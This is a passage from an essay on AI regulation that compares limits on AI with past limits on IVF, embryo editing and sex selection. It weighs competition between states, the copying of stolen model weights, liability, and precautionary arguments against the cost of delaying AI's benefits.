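Competition between states mostly counts against national limits on AI. Germany could ban embryo testing without fearing that Belgium would gain power over it by allowing the tests. Governments do fear that rivals will gain power over them through AI, and Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei as holding that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. The US and China have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The 1967 space treaty, Harding's example, shows that rivals can agree on rules in a tense period, although neither side then had a commercial space industry to protect.

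Breaching a limit is much more serious for AI because model weights can be copied. He Jiankui edited embryos that became three children, and when the authorities stopped him, no one else could use his embryos to produce more. Someone who stole a dangerous model could copy it in hours and pass it on, and the developer could not recall the copies. The limit on edited births seems to have survived one violation, but that gives little reason to expect that a limit on AI would. A rule for models that could do great damage has to work before the first theft or release, which favours requiring a licence before training over a review before sale.

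AI can also harm people who never chose to use it, such as those killed in an attack planned with an AI model. The risks of IVF fell mainly on patients and their children, so critics had to explain why the state should overrule the parents. A developer whose model can harm outsiders has less claim than those parents to be left alone. The closest reproductive parallel is sex selection in Asia, where parents' private decisions together caused a shortage of women that affected everybody.

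Limits that prevent harm to third parties are easier to justify but may be harder to keep. Italian couples could show a court how Law 40 had hurt them. Companies and users will be able to make similar complaints about an AI limit, while the people it protects will never know that it protected them. Legal liability could help the victims of ordinary accidents. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed AI safety laws. But no company could compensate the victims of a worldwide catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits would be too weak to deter companies from risking one.

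### What if the early line is in the wrong place?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers it "often wrong" to assume that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. The history of IVF gives this view some support, because most of the harm that critics expected to children and families did not appear, and the delay that Kass wanted would have deprived infertile couples of years of treatment.

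Legislators may also target the wrong source of harm. Germany's embryo law did not cover a later method of testing, and some critics of sex selection focused on fertility clinics when nearly all the harm came from the use of ultrasound. An AI law written today might concentrate on the largest training runs and overlook dangers from smaller models working together or from new ways of using old models.

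People who want strict limits on AI reply that a single disaster could outweigh many false alarms. Häggström compares the current situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He argues that a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop rather than slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour.

This reply works if the limits prevent more harm than they do. Suppose governments adopt 20 limits that each do society the same amount of harm, and only one of them prevents a disaster. The limits are worth having if the disaster would do more than 20 times as much harm as one limit does. If that one limit had only an even chance of preventing the disaster, the disaster would have to do more than 40 times as much harm. A danger that could kill millions of people easily meets either condition.

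The calculation assumes that one warning in 20 is right, and we can't learn from IVF how often warnings about AI will be right. Kass could also have used the same reasoning against the first IVF birth, but if Louise Brown had been badly harmed, doctors could have stopped before many other children suffered. The reply is therefore much stronger for AI dangers that could spread before anyone intervened, such as help with a weapon that causes a pandemic, than for harms that regulators could notice and correct.

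Even then, stopping AI may do more harm than stopping the car in Häggström's image, because a parked car harms nobody. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, a long delay would mean that other patients die of diseases that could have been cured. Limiting only the models with the most dangerous abilities would preserve more of those benefits than a general halt, but only if someone can identify those models.
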